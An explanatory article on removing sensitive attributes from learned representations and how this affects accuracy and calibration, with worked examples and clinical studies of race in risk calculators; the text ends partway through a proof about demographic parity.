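# Why removing sensitive attributes from learned representations can reduce predictive accuracy, and when it does not

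## What it means to remove a sensitive attribute from a representation

Many predictive models first turn an input, such as a text or an image, into a list of numbers called a representation, and then compute a prediction from it. The representation often reveals a person's sex, race or age, even when the developers trained the model for an unrelated task and never supplied those facts. Such characteristics are called sensitive attributes (A in the formulas) when a prediction should not depend on them. For more than a decade, researchers have built methods to remove this information, under names such as concept erasure, debiasing and fair representation learning. Removal here means any change that makes a sensitive attribute harder to read from a representation. Removal also changes the predictions, often making them less accurate but under some conditions more accurate.

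### Why a representation holds sex, race or age

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained models to predict which of 28 occupations each person had from the text after the first sentence. In its invented example, the text describes Nancy Lee's degree and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the correct answer is "nurse". The simplest representation in the study has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the biography and 0 if it does not. The study also used a neural network, which computes a list of numbers from the text. Training adjusts this computation to make the predicted occupations as accurate as possible.

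The word list includes sex because "she" has its own entry. The reason is less obvious in the network, where training favours whatever lowers the prediction error, and information about sex can do that. Only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data were women, so signs that a biography describes a woman are weak evidence against "surgeon".

A representation can also encode an attribute that doesn't help with the task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets for tasks such as predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that race, gender or age did not predict the answer, but could still recover all three from the representations at better than chance. Vocabulary and spelling that help with the task also differ between groups of writers, and ordinary training does not penalise a network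 for encoding that difference.

To test whether a representation carries a sensitive attribute, researchers usually freeze the model and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the representation. If the probe beats chance on people it was not trained on, the representation carries the attribute. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, probed a chest X-ray model trained without demographic labels. Their probe scored a random woman's X-ray as more likely female than a random man's about 92 times in 100. It also predicted race, which three radiologists could barely guess from the same images.

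A successful probe shows that the representation contains the attribute, but not that the predictions depend on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the two separately in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

### Who wanted it removed, and why

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) stated the aim that most later work has kept. The new representation should lose whatever identifies a person as a member of the protected group and keep as much else as possible. The method gave each person a probability of belonging to each of a small set of prototypes. Training balanced three penalties: one for assigning members of the protected group to a prototype more or less often than other people, one for reconstructing the original data poorly from the prototypes, and one for errors in predicting the outcome.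 The developer chose the weight of each penalty, so some loss of accuracy was part of the design from the start.

The obvious motive for removing a sensitive attribute is equal treatment in credit, hiring, insurance and similar decisions. Adjusting the final predictions can serve the same goal and is often easier, but a representation can be passed to other parties and reused. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party that prepares the data and a vendor that builds any classifier it likes on top. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) extends this to a data owner who sells representations to outside firms, some of which care only about accuracy and some of which might want to discriminate. If the owner removes the attribute before the sale, they don't need to trust the buyers or know what the buyers intend to predict.

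Privacy is a related reason to remove a sensitive attribute, because anyone who receives an unaltered representation can train a probe to infer the race or age of people who never disclosed it.

### Three kinds of removal

The simplest way to remove an attribute is to leave it out of the inputs, for example by deleting the column for sex from a table of loan applicants. In the biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs" before building the representation. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective because other features can act as proxies for the missing one. The word "husband", for example, is a proxy for sex. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition,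 where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes.

A more demanding kind trains the model against an adversary. Three components learn together. An encoder turns the input into a representation, a task classifier predicts the outcome from it, and an adversary, which is in effect a probe running during training, predicts the sensitive attribute from the same numbers. The adversary adjusts itself to make fewer mistakes. The encoder adjusts itself to help the task classifier and to make the adversary fail, which amounts to minimising

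task error − λ × adversary error,

where λ sets how heavily removal counts against prediction. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. When the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute appears to be gone, but the appearance can mislead. Elazar and Goldberg trained a fresh classifier on the finished representations, with the same design as the adversary, and it recovered part of what the adversary had missed. A separate probe after training is therefore the safer test.

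The remaining kind of method edits finished representations without changing the original model, which suits people whose large pretrained model is too expensive to retrain. The edit may be linear or nonlinear. A linear edit finds the directions along which the groups differ and gives every representation the same position along them. Afterwards no linear probe, meaning one that only multiplies the numbers by weights and adds them up, can tell the groups apart, though other probes may still succeed. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for every woman and, with equal chance, +1 or −1 for every man. The two averages are the same, and a linear probe ranks a random man above a random woman exactly half the time. A probe that squares the number first identifies everyone correctly.

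Nonlinear removal tries to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, so that no type of probe can recover it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to rewrite the representation and another to reconstruct the original from the rewritten version plus the attribute. A penalty discourages dependence between the rewritten version and the attribute. If the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the rewriting has removed only the attribute. The proof assumes that the attribute was originally independent of the remaining content. When the two are entangled, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge, it is impossible to remove the attribute completely and preserve all the other content.

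### Two definitions of equal treatment

Researchers usually judge the resulting predictions by one of two rules. Write Y for the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the prediction. Demographic parity requires each group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same comparison only among people with the same outcome:

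P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay it. A bank that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those 140 people. Its decisions satisfy equalized odds, since every applicant who would repay gets a loan and no one else does, whatever their sex. But they violate demographic parity, because the bank approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ruling out this perfect predictor. They also object that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, as long as the approval rates match. Its defenders can reply that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination, in which case agreement with them is a poor standard of fairness.

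Each rule corresponds to a form of removal. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same pairing. Overall removal makes the representation carry no information about the attribute across the whole population. The representations of men and women then have the same distribution, so any decision rule applied to them gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions. This guarantees demographic parity for every buyer in the data owner's story. Conditional removal makes the representation uninformative about the attribute among people with the same outcome, which gives equalized odds by the same reasoning. In adversarial training, the two can differ only slightly. For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues also give the adversary the outcome and average its score over each combination of group and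 outcome.

The converse does not hold, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies both rules no matter how much information about the attribute its representation contains. The guarantee also depends on how completely the attribute was removed. If the edit only prevents linear classifiers from recovering the attribute, a nonlinear classifier built on the representation may still treat the groups differently.

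### Three measures of accuracy

The error rate is the share of people whose predicted outcome is wrong. Most models produce a probability, so computing their error rate requires choosing a threshold, often 50%, above which a prediction counts as positive. AUC, short for area under the curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the people who receive a probability of 80% should turn out positive.

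These measures can disagree sharply. Consider 100 patients, 50 of them ill. Model 1 gives 50 patients an 80% probability of illness, and 40 of them are ill. It gives the other 50 a 20% probability, and 10 of them are ill. At a 50% threshold, it makes 20 mistakes. Pairing each ill patient with each healthy one gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The model ranks 1,600 pairs correctly and 100 wrongly, and ties on 800. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is (1,600 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.80. The other three models are applied to the same patients.

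| Model | Probabilities it gives | Error rate | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% and 20% | 20% | 0.80 | exact |
| 2 | 99% and 1%, to the same patients | 20% | 0.80 | poor: 99% where 80% are ill |
| 3 | 0.8% and 0.2%, to the same patients | 50% | 0.80 | very poor |
| 4 | 50% to everyone | 50% | 0.50 | exact |

Model 3 is model 1 with every probability divided by 100, an example that *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses to show what AUC leaves out. The ranking stays the same, but a doctor who relied on the probabilities would treat nobody. Model 4 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between patients. The error rate can also mislead when the outcome is rare. If 50 people in 1,000 are ill, a model that gives everyone a probability of 5% has an error rate of only 5% and an AUC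 of 0.5.

When studying sensitive attributes, calibration needs to be checked within each group. Suppose the 50 patients to whom model 1 assigns an 80% probability of illness are 25 men, 24 of them ill, and 25 women, 16 of them ill. The prediction is exactly right overall, but the true frequency is 96% for the men and 64% for the women. A model without sex as an input cannot correct this unless some other feature carries the same information.

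### The question in exact form

The cost of removal is a difference between two models, and the baseline is the unconstrained model: the same model trained only to predict the outcome, with no removal. For edited representations, the baseline is the same classifier on the unedited version. If the measure is the error rate, then

cost = error rate with removal − error rate of the unconstrained model.

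A positive number means removal hurts accuracy, and a negative number means it helps. For AUC, the subtraction is reversed because higher is better.

A claim about how much accuracy a method loses, compared with the unconstrained model, means little unless it specifies the test data, the measure and the level of removal. The test data may come from the same population as the training data or from a different hospital, country or decade, and its outcomes may be the recorded ones or the true ones. The measure matters because a method that turned model 1 into model 2 would leave AUC unchanged but make calibration much worse. The level of removal matters because a small λ may leave most of the attribute readable and barely affect the predictions. This is why *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) plots task performance against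 how much a probe can still read, rather than reporting a single figure for each method.

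## When a sensitive attribute helps prediction, and what stands in for it

How much accuracy falls when a sensitive attribute is removed depends on how much the unconstrained model gained from it. That gain can be small even when the attribute is strongly linked to the outcome. Suppose women repay loans more often than men, but only because they carry less debt. A lender who already knows each applicant's debts gains nothing from learning their sex, while a lender who knows only their age gains a good deal.

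### What counts as useful signal

Write X for all the features other than the sensitive attribute A. The attribute carries useful signal if, for at least some people,

P(Y = 1 | X, A) ≠ P(Y = 1 | X).

In words, people with identical features X have the outcome at different rates depending on their group. Conditional mutual information measures how much this matters:

I(Y; A | X) = average of log [ P(Y | X, A) / P(Y | X) ].

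The average covers the whole population, and each person's term uses the probabilities of the outcome that person actually had. Suppose a patient's other features imply a 20% risk of illness, and adding the attribute raises the estimate to 30%. If she falls ill, her term is log(0.30/0.20), which is positive because the attribute moved the prediction toward the actual outcome. If she stays well, her term is log(0.70/0.80), which is negative. The average itself cannot be negative. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

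*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) scores each ordinary feature by the information a predictor loses when that feature is deleted. The score is zero exactly when the outcome is independent of the feature given all the others. The same formula works for a sensitive attribute. Two of the paper's examples show why a feature's correlation with the outcome is a poor substitute for this score. If a data set contains the same column twice, each copy may predict the outcome well, but deleting one loses no information. Two features can also be useless separately but determine the outcome together, as when an event happens if and only if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads.

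A sensitive attribute can be unrelated to an outcome on its own and still help predict it when combined with other information. Suppose women recover from an illness only if they take a drug, men recover only if they don't, and half of each sex takes it. Half of each sex then recovers, so sex alone doesn't help predict recovery. But a doctor who knows whether a patient took the drug can predict recovery perfectly if they also know the patient's sex.

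A similar formula applies to the mean squared error, also called the Brier error. This is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, scored as 1 or 0. The best model without the attribute has a larger error than the best model with it, by

average of [ P(Y = 1 | X, A) − P(Y = 1 | X) ]².

This holds because the best prediction without the attribute is an average of the best predictions with it. The gap is zero exactly when the conditional mutual information is zero. Both formulas describe the best possible predictor on the population, but a model fitted to limited data can get worse when it is given another input.

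### Why an attribute might add something

Conditional mutual information measures how much an attribute adds to prediction, but not why. The attribute may directly cause the outcome. Lung capacity declines with age in healthy people, so age helps to predict it. Other people's reactions to the attribute can also affect the outcome. If an employer rejects women because they are women, sex helps to predict who gets hired.

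A sensitive attribute can also help prediction by standing in for causes nobody measured. In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer Screening Eligibility*, Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) studied a model that predicts death from lung cancer among people who have smoked. African American people had a 48% higher risk than white people with the same age, education, smoking history and other recorded risk factors. Landy and colleagues think biology explains part of the difference, but they also point to unmeasured exposures, such as pollution and mentholated cigarettes, which smokers can inhale more deeply. The model includes how many cigarettes people smoked but not the amount of carcinogens that reached their lungs, so race may supply some of the missing information. Race can also stand in for unmeasured deprivation and poor access to care.

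The signal may also be an artefact of how the data were collected and recorded. Suppose a clinic asks most white patients but only some Black patients about family history of cancer, and its database stores "no" for anyone not asked. A "no" is then less reliable for a Black patient, and a model that knows the patient's race can adjust for this. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a colon cancer study in which adjusting for race compensated for group differences in the quality of key predictors. Errors in the recorded outcome can also create a false signal.

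How long a sensitive attribute remains predictive depends on why it is predictive. Better measurement can make a marker redundant, and better record-keeping can eliminate an artefact, but neither changes the effect of a direct cause. This may not matter to a doctor who only wants today's best estimate. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that race is one more covariate in a risk assessment, and that using it requires no causal link between race and illness. He accepts that knowing a patient's DNA and environment might make race irrelevant, which is the same point as in the definition above, where I(Y; A | X) depends on what X contains.

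### Proxies, and why omitting differs from erasing

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that correlates with the sensitive attribute and so can stand in for it. In redlining, US banks and insurers once denied services to residents of certain neighbourhoods, and zip code stood in for race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives musical taste as another possible proxy for race and notes that several features can form a proxy together even if each seems harmless alone.

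Tschantz surveyed definitions of a proxy and found that writers confuse how well a feature can recreate the sensitive attribute with whether a model uses that feature to make predictions. A probe tests only how well the attribute can be recreated. In a lending data set, for example, zip code may predict race very well even if the credit score doesn't use zip codes.

Tschantz also describes substitution, where a model starts to use a proxy because it no longer has the attribute. This usually happens when a developer deletes an input and retrains the model, because the proxies remain and training gives them more weight. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) shows that deletion is enough to avoid discrimination through proxies when no proxy, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home, has a causal influence on the model's features. A model that reads job applications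 rarely meets that condition, since the language someone speaks at home can affect every sentence they write.

Erasing the attribute goes much further than omitting it. In *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024), "unawareness" requires only that the attribute is not one of the features, while "decorrelation" requires that the features have no correlation with it, which takes an extra processing step before classification. Overall removal is stricter still, because it rules out every kind of statistical dependence, not just correlation.

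These operations have different costs. Omitting A from a model that also has X loses I(Y; A | X). Erasing A from X means replacing X with a representation Z that carries no information about the attribute. Compared with a model that has X, this loses

I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z),

where I(Y; X) is the information that X provides about the outcome, with nothing else known. Strong proxies make omission cheap, because X already contains most of what A would add. The same proxies tend to make erasing expensive if they also help to predict the outcome, because the method has to alter them. In the extreme case, X reveals the attribute perfectly. Omission then costs exactly nothing, and it also hides nothing.

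Models of text and images are often near this extreme. Yang and colleagues probed a chest X-ray model and found that it encoded patients' sex, even though sex was not an input, so deleting a column for sex would have made little difference. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) points out that with unstructured data it isn't always clear whether an algorithm is race-aware.

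### A worked example

In a hypothetical population split equally between two groups, the outcome occurs in 30% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group. A two-valued proxy matches a person's group 90% of the time and is unrelated to the outcome within each group. Three models use different information to predict the outcome.

A model that uses the attribute predicts 30% for one group and 10% for the other. When a model correctly predicts a probability p, its mean squared error is p(1 − p), so the overall error is ½(0.3 × 0.7) + ½(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.150.

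A model with only the proxy predicts 28% for people whose proxy indicates the high-risk group, because 90% of them belong to that group and 10% do not (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%). It predicts 12% for everyone else. Its error is ½(0.28 × 0.72) + ½(0.12 × 0.88) = 0.1536. A model with neither the proxy nor the sensitive attribute predicts 20% for everyone, and its error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160.

| Information in the model | Predictions | Mean squared error | Error rate at a 50% threshold | AUC |
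|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 30% and 10% | 0.150 | 20% | 0.656 |
| Proxy only | 28% and 12% | 0.1536 | 20% | 0.625 |
| Neither | 20% | 0.160 | 20% | 0.500 |

The proxy recovers 64% of the improvement that the attribute would bring. The attribute provides about 0.047 bits of information on its own, but only about 0.017 bits once the model has the proxy. The second number, the conditional mutual information, is the information lost by omitting the attribute here.

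The error rate does not reflect any of this. Every predicted probability is below 50%, so all three models predict that nobody has the outcome and are wrong about the same 20% of people. Judged by error rate alone, the attribute would seem useless.

The result changes at a lower threshold. Suppose a clinic offers treatment to anyone with a risk above 25%, and 1,000 people apply, of whom 200 will fall ill. With the attribute, the clinic treats the 500 people in the high-risk group, including 150 of the 200 who will fall ill. With the proxy, it also treats 500 people, but 50 of them belong to the low-risk group, and it treats 140 of those who will fall ill. With neither the attribute nor the proxy, it treats nobody.

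Calibration within groups also gets worse without the attribute. The ratio of expected to observed cases is 1 when the average prediction for a group is right. For the high-risk group, this ratio is 1.00 with the attribute, 0.88 with the proxy and 0.67 with neither. For the low-risk group, it is 1.00, 1.36 and 2.00, respectively. Each model is still perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole.

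If a developer wants the proxy-only model to carry no information about the group, the developer has to discard the proxy, because nothing in it is independent of the group. The proxy is the model's only feature, so the model falls to the bottom row. Omitting the attribute raised the squared error by 0.0036, and erasing the proxy adds another 0.0064. Even with better features, a gap in base rates sets a minimum on how much error erasing adds.

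### Clinical calculators with and without race

Medicine has tested omission more thoroughly than most fields. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor. By May 2026, medical societies had removed it from the standard equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Many researchers have compared models with and without it. These studies omit the input or replace it with other measurements, but leave any proxies for race in the model. Their results can therefore show how omitting race affects accuracy, but not how erasing it from a representation would.

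Kerlikowske and colleagues tested a model that doctors use to decide how often women should have breast screening and who might need extra imaging. The data covered 931,186 women aged 40 to 74 and included 1,870 advanced breast cancers. The researchers fitted the model with age, family history, previous biopsies, body mass index, breast density, and race and ethnicity, then fitted it again without race and ethnicity. The AUC barely changed, from 0.682 to 0.677.

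Removing race changed calibration a great deal. Among women who had annual screening, the ratio of expected to observed advanced cancers for Black women fell from 1.00 to 0.61. About 8.3 in 10,000 Black women developed an advanced cancer within a year of a screen, and the model without race predicted 5.1. It overpredicted for Asian women, with a ratio of 1.28. The original model's ratio of 1.00 is weak evidence of good calibration, because a logistic regression with a term for each group almost automatically reproduces that group's total in its own training data. The 0.61 is more informative because it shows that age, breast density and the other predictors could not make up for the missing attribute.

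These errors affect who gets extra attention. Removing race from the model lowered the share of Black women's advanced cancers placed in the intermediate or high-risk categories from 75.3% to 47.5%, and raised the share for Asian women from 6.1% to 16.7%. It also lowered the share of all Black women in those categories from 58.5% to 24.1%, which would spare many healthy women additional tests. Kerlikowske and colleagues still favour keeping race in the model, because Black women have the highest rate of advanced cancer and would lose the most detections.

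The overall AUC did not reveal the problem, partly because white women accounted for 71% of the annual mammograms and Black women for 9%, so most of the pairs used to compute it did not include a Black woman. Dropping race also raises or lowers predicted risk for everyone in a group together, which leaves the ranking within the group nearly intact. The AUC for Black women alone rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.656.

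Lung cancer screening shows the same pattern. Landy and colleagues refitted a model that estimates how much life a smoker would gain from screening, based on the risk of lung cancer death and life expectancy. After they removed race, the ratio of expected to observed lung cancer deaths among African American people fell from 1.03 to 0.72, while AUC hardly changed. The number of African American people eligible for screening fell by 39%, while eligibility rose by 108% among Hispanic Americans and 73% among Asian Americans. By the original model's estimates, screening would have given the African American people who lost eligibility an average of 18.5 more days of life, compared with about 14 days for the newly eligible Hispanic and Asian Americans. The calibration figures are uncertain, especially for Asian Americans, who had only four lung cancer deaths in the validation data.

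Very little stood in for race in the lung model. The weights on smoking history, education and the other predictors barely changed when the model was refit without race. If those features had been good proxies, training would have shifted weight onto them. Erasing race from the features themselves would have had a different effect. Among current smokers, 63% of African Americans had smoked less than the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years, compared with 34% of white people. To make the features independent of race, a developer would have had to remove this difference from smoking history, which is one of the model's main predictors.

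Landy and colleagues also used race selectively, keeping it in the estimate of lung cancer risk, where it helps African American people to qualify. For life expectancy, they repeated the calculation as if the person were white and used whichever result showed the greater benefit from screening. As a result, a short life expectancy that reflects poor access to care no longer disqualifies anyone. Eligibility among African American people rose by 13%, and nobody became ineligible.

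The evidence from colorectal cancer is more mixed. Khor, Haupt and colleagues predicted whether the disease would return in 4,230 patients after surgery (*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, 2023). AUC was 0.75 with or without race. The calibration slope for Black patients, which should be 1, was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, so the model without race overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones.

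At a 5% risk threshold, adding race reduced the share of recurrences that the model missed from 10.0% to 1.6% among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but raised it from 3.1% to 7.9% among white patients. Khor and colleagues found that net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against the unnecessary follow-up it causes, was slightly higher without race (65.4% of the maximum) than with it (64.6%). Race improved calibration for Black patients, but at this threshold it mostly shifted errors between groups.

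Using race more heavily made the predictions worse. Khor and colleagues tried a model in which every predictor could have a different effect in each group, and also tried fitting a separate model for each group. Both approaches had an AUC of 0.73. Some groups had only about 500 patients, too few to estimate so many effects reliably. Extra information never makes the ideal model less accurate, but it can do so for a model fitted to a small sample.

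### When better predictions change few decisions

A badly calibrated model can still lead to nearly the same decisions as a well-calibrated one. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 US adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. Without race and ethnicity in the model, about 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes. Adding family history, waist measurement, income, health insurance and other features did not correct the error.

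Guidelines recommend screening people with a risk above about 1.5%. At that threshold, the models with and without race gave the same recommendation to 84% of Asian people, 93% of white people, 96% of Hispanic people and 97% of Black people. The rest had risks close to the threshold, where the benefits and costs of screening nearly cancel out, so a wrong recommendation did them little harm. Assuming a screening test costs $100, including the patient's time, the model with race was worth about $1.50 more per person.

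Coots and colleagues expect this to hold for many medical decisions, as long as the threshold is set where costs equal benefits. That condition fails when resources are scarce. If the budget covered tests for only the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would rise to about 6%, and many people just below it would benefit a lot from a test. The advantage of using race would then be about ten times as large for minority groups. The breast cancer categories resemble this case because they depend on a woman's rank in the population, not on a balance of costs and benefits. Omitting race also changed more classifications there: at least 34% of Black women dropped out of the top two risk categories, whereas the diabetes recommendation changed for 16% of Asian people.

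### When omitting race costs nothing

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, found almost no loss of accuracy on any overall measure when they left race out of a model's inputs. They trained neural networks on 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. The other inputs included age, sex, vital signs, mode of arrival, the nurse's urgency rating and the patient's main complaint in free text. They trained the model with and without race, repeated this 50 times and averaged the predictions to reduce random variation. AUC was 0.8381 without race and 0.8388 with it. Accuracy was 76.75% in both cases.

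Race still changed the predictions, raising the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for white patients and lowering it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. When the researchers randomly shuffled the race labels in a version of the data with equal-sized groups, these shifts largely disappeared.

Adding race to the model lowered its sensitivity, the share of admitted patients for whom it predicted admission, from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients. Among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the validation data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions and raised about 775 fewer false alarms. These changes nearly cancel, so accuracy stayed the same.

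The same mechanism explains this result and the seemingly opposite breast cancer result. Adding a sensitive attribute moves each group's predictions towards the outcome rate in that group's records. Black women have a high rate of advanced breast cancer, so adding race raised their predicted risk, and the model found more of their cancers. Black patients in the Boston data had a lower admission rate than white patients (28.6% against 43.4%), so adding race lowered their predictions, and the model missed more of their admissions. Sensitivity tends to rise for the group with the higher recorded rate and fall for the group with the lower one.

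Whether that is an improvement depends on what the records mean. An advanced cancer is a finding in a pathology report, whereas a hospital admission is a decision by doctors and sometimes by the patient. If staff admitted Black patients less readily than equally sick white patients, race would help predict admissions but mislead anyone trying to identify who needed a bed. Licoppe and colleagues could not separate these explanations because their data lacked most of the social and economic factors that might account for the gap. They recommend leaving race out unless someone has first checked its effects. Omitting it barely reduced their overall accuracy, so there is little reason to reject that advice.

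### Replacing race with what it stands for

Many critics object to using race in these models even where it improves prediction. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, describes race as a sociocultural construct, not a biological variable. On this view, race predicts illness because it stands in for things doctors could measure directly, such as poverty, pollution and poor access to care, and a model that uses race treats a rough social category as a fact about the patient's body.

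History supports this objection. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces the adjustment of lung measurements for race to the nineteenth century, when Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, found lower lung capacity in enslaved people and presented it as proof that they were fit for slavery, without considering malnutrition or living conditions. More recently, the standard kidney equation included race in a way that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16%, which concealed disease and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

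If race only stands in for underlying causes, then I(Y; A | X) should shrink as X includes more of those causes. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao et al., 2025) tested this on the lung capacity of 159,893 healthy adults in the UK and the US. It trained equations on the British data and tested them on both populations. For Black participants, an equation using age, sex, height, sitting height and waist circumference had an average error 13% lower in the UK and 24% lower in the US than the race-neutral equation that medical societies now recommend. Sitting height helps because people of equal height can differ in trunk length, and the lungs are in the trunk.

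Shah and colleagues then added race to each equation to see how much it still contributed. In the US data, it reduced the error for Black participants by 29.5% when the equation had only age, sex and height, by 20.5% once it had sitting height, and by 0.9% once it also had waist circumference. This fits the objection, but the British data support it less, since race still reduced the error by 40.3% after both body measurements were included. Race may look redundant in the US data partly because the adjustment for it fits poorly there. The adjustment was estimated from British participants, among whom the gap in lung capacity between Black and white people was wider than in the US (871 against 687 millilitres, after allowing for age and sex).

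Race transferred even less well for other groups. Adding it increased the error for Asian participants in the US by 2% to 19%, depending on the other inputs. The British data did not identify Hispanic people, so the equation treated Hispanic participants as "Other", and adding race increased the error for them by up to 36%.

In the same study, income, education, smoke exposure and pollution explained almost none of the racial gap in lung capacity once the equation included body measurements. Immigration status improved predictions in the UK but made them much worse for Hispanic participants in the US. Shah and colleagues suggest that a person's current circumstances are a poor guide to what they breathed and ate as a child, when their lungs were growing. Social measures explained more in a study of 48,170 Americans described by Horsfall and colleagues, where income, food security, education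 and similar factors fully accounted for a 60% higher rate of premature death among Black people.

Childbirth and kidney medicine offer clearer examples of clinical factors successfully replacing race. The older calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean assigned Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance of success. Its 2021 replacement uses chronic hypertension and other clinical factors instead of race, and Horsfall and colleagues report that it predicts equally well. For the kidney, a race-free equation that combines two blood markers, creatinine and cystatin C, is more accurate than race-free equations that use only one of them, and its errors differ less between Black and other patients.

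The largest test so far is in heart disease, where the American Heart Association developed the PREVENT equations, which leave out race, to replace an older race-based set. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* describes how the new equations, which use data on 3.2 million adults, add measures of kidney function and offer an optional index of neighbourhood deprivation. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, which followed 1,998 Black and white adults, the new equations ranked people by their risk of cardiovascular death about 6% better than the old ones, with a similar gain for both groups. This does not show that dropping race helped, because the new equations also use more recent data and different predictors.

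More direct comparisons show little effect on how well the equations rank people by risk. *Assessing cardiovascular disease risk and social determinants of health* describes a US cohort in which replacing race with social measures in the old equations neither improved nor worsened performance. Xia, An and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health at Individual and Area Levels*, found that neighbourhood measures alone did not improve the old equations' ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk people.

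Decisions changed more than rankings, as in cancer screening. Horsfall and colleagues report that PREVENT cut the share of Black adults in the high-risk category from 10.9% to 5.1%, which could restrict their access to statins. Some of that drop may be a correction, because the original version of the older equations overestimated most patients' risk. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found that the deprivation index only partly offset the larger fall in eligibility among Black patients.

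In some populations, race still adds information after every other available predictor is included. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports cardiovascular events in 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients. The statistical procedure that chose the predictors kept Black race in the model. Without it, the model would underestimate the risk of a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points, and by more for those at higher risk. The study argues against using the deprivation index instead of race because the index describes a zip code, not a person, so two neighbours receive the same score even if only one of them is poor.

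## Different base rates and the price of independence

In the worked example above, the outcome occurred in 30% of one group and 10% of the other. These shares are the groups' base rates, and the 20-point difference is the base-rate gap. Overall removal guarantees demographic parity, which means the model predicts the outcome equally often in each group. If the base rates differ, some of those predictions must be wrong.

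### A minimum on the errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how much error this forces. For any classifier that satisfies demographic parity,

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ base-rate gap.

In the bank example from the first section, 80 of 100 male applicants and 60 of 100 female applicants would repay, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the bank approves the same share of men and women, its error rate for men and its error rate for women must add up to at least 20%.

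The proof has two steps. The first is that a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its approval rate. If 80 men would repay and the bank approves 70, it must have refused at least 10 who would repay. It may have made more mistakes, because refusing one more man who would repay and approving one who wouldn't leaves both totals unchanged.

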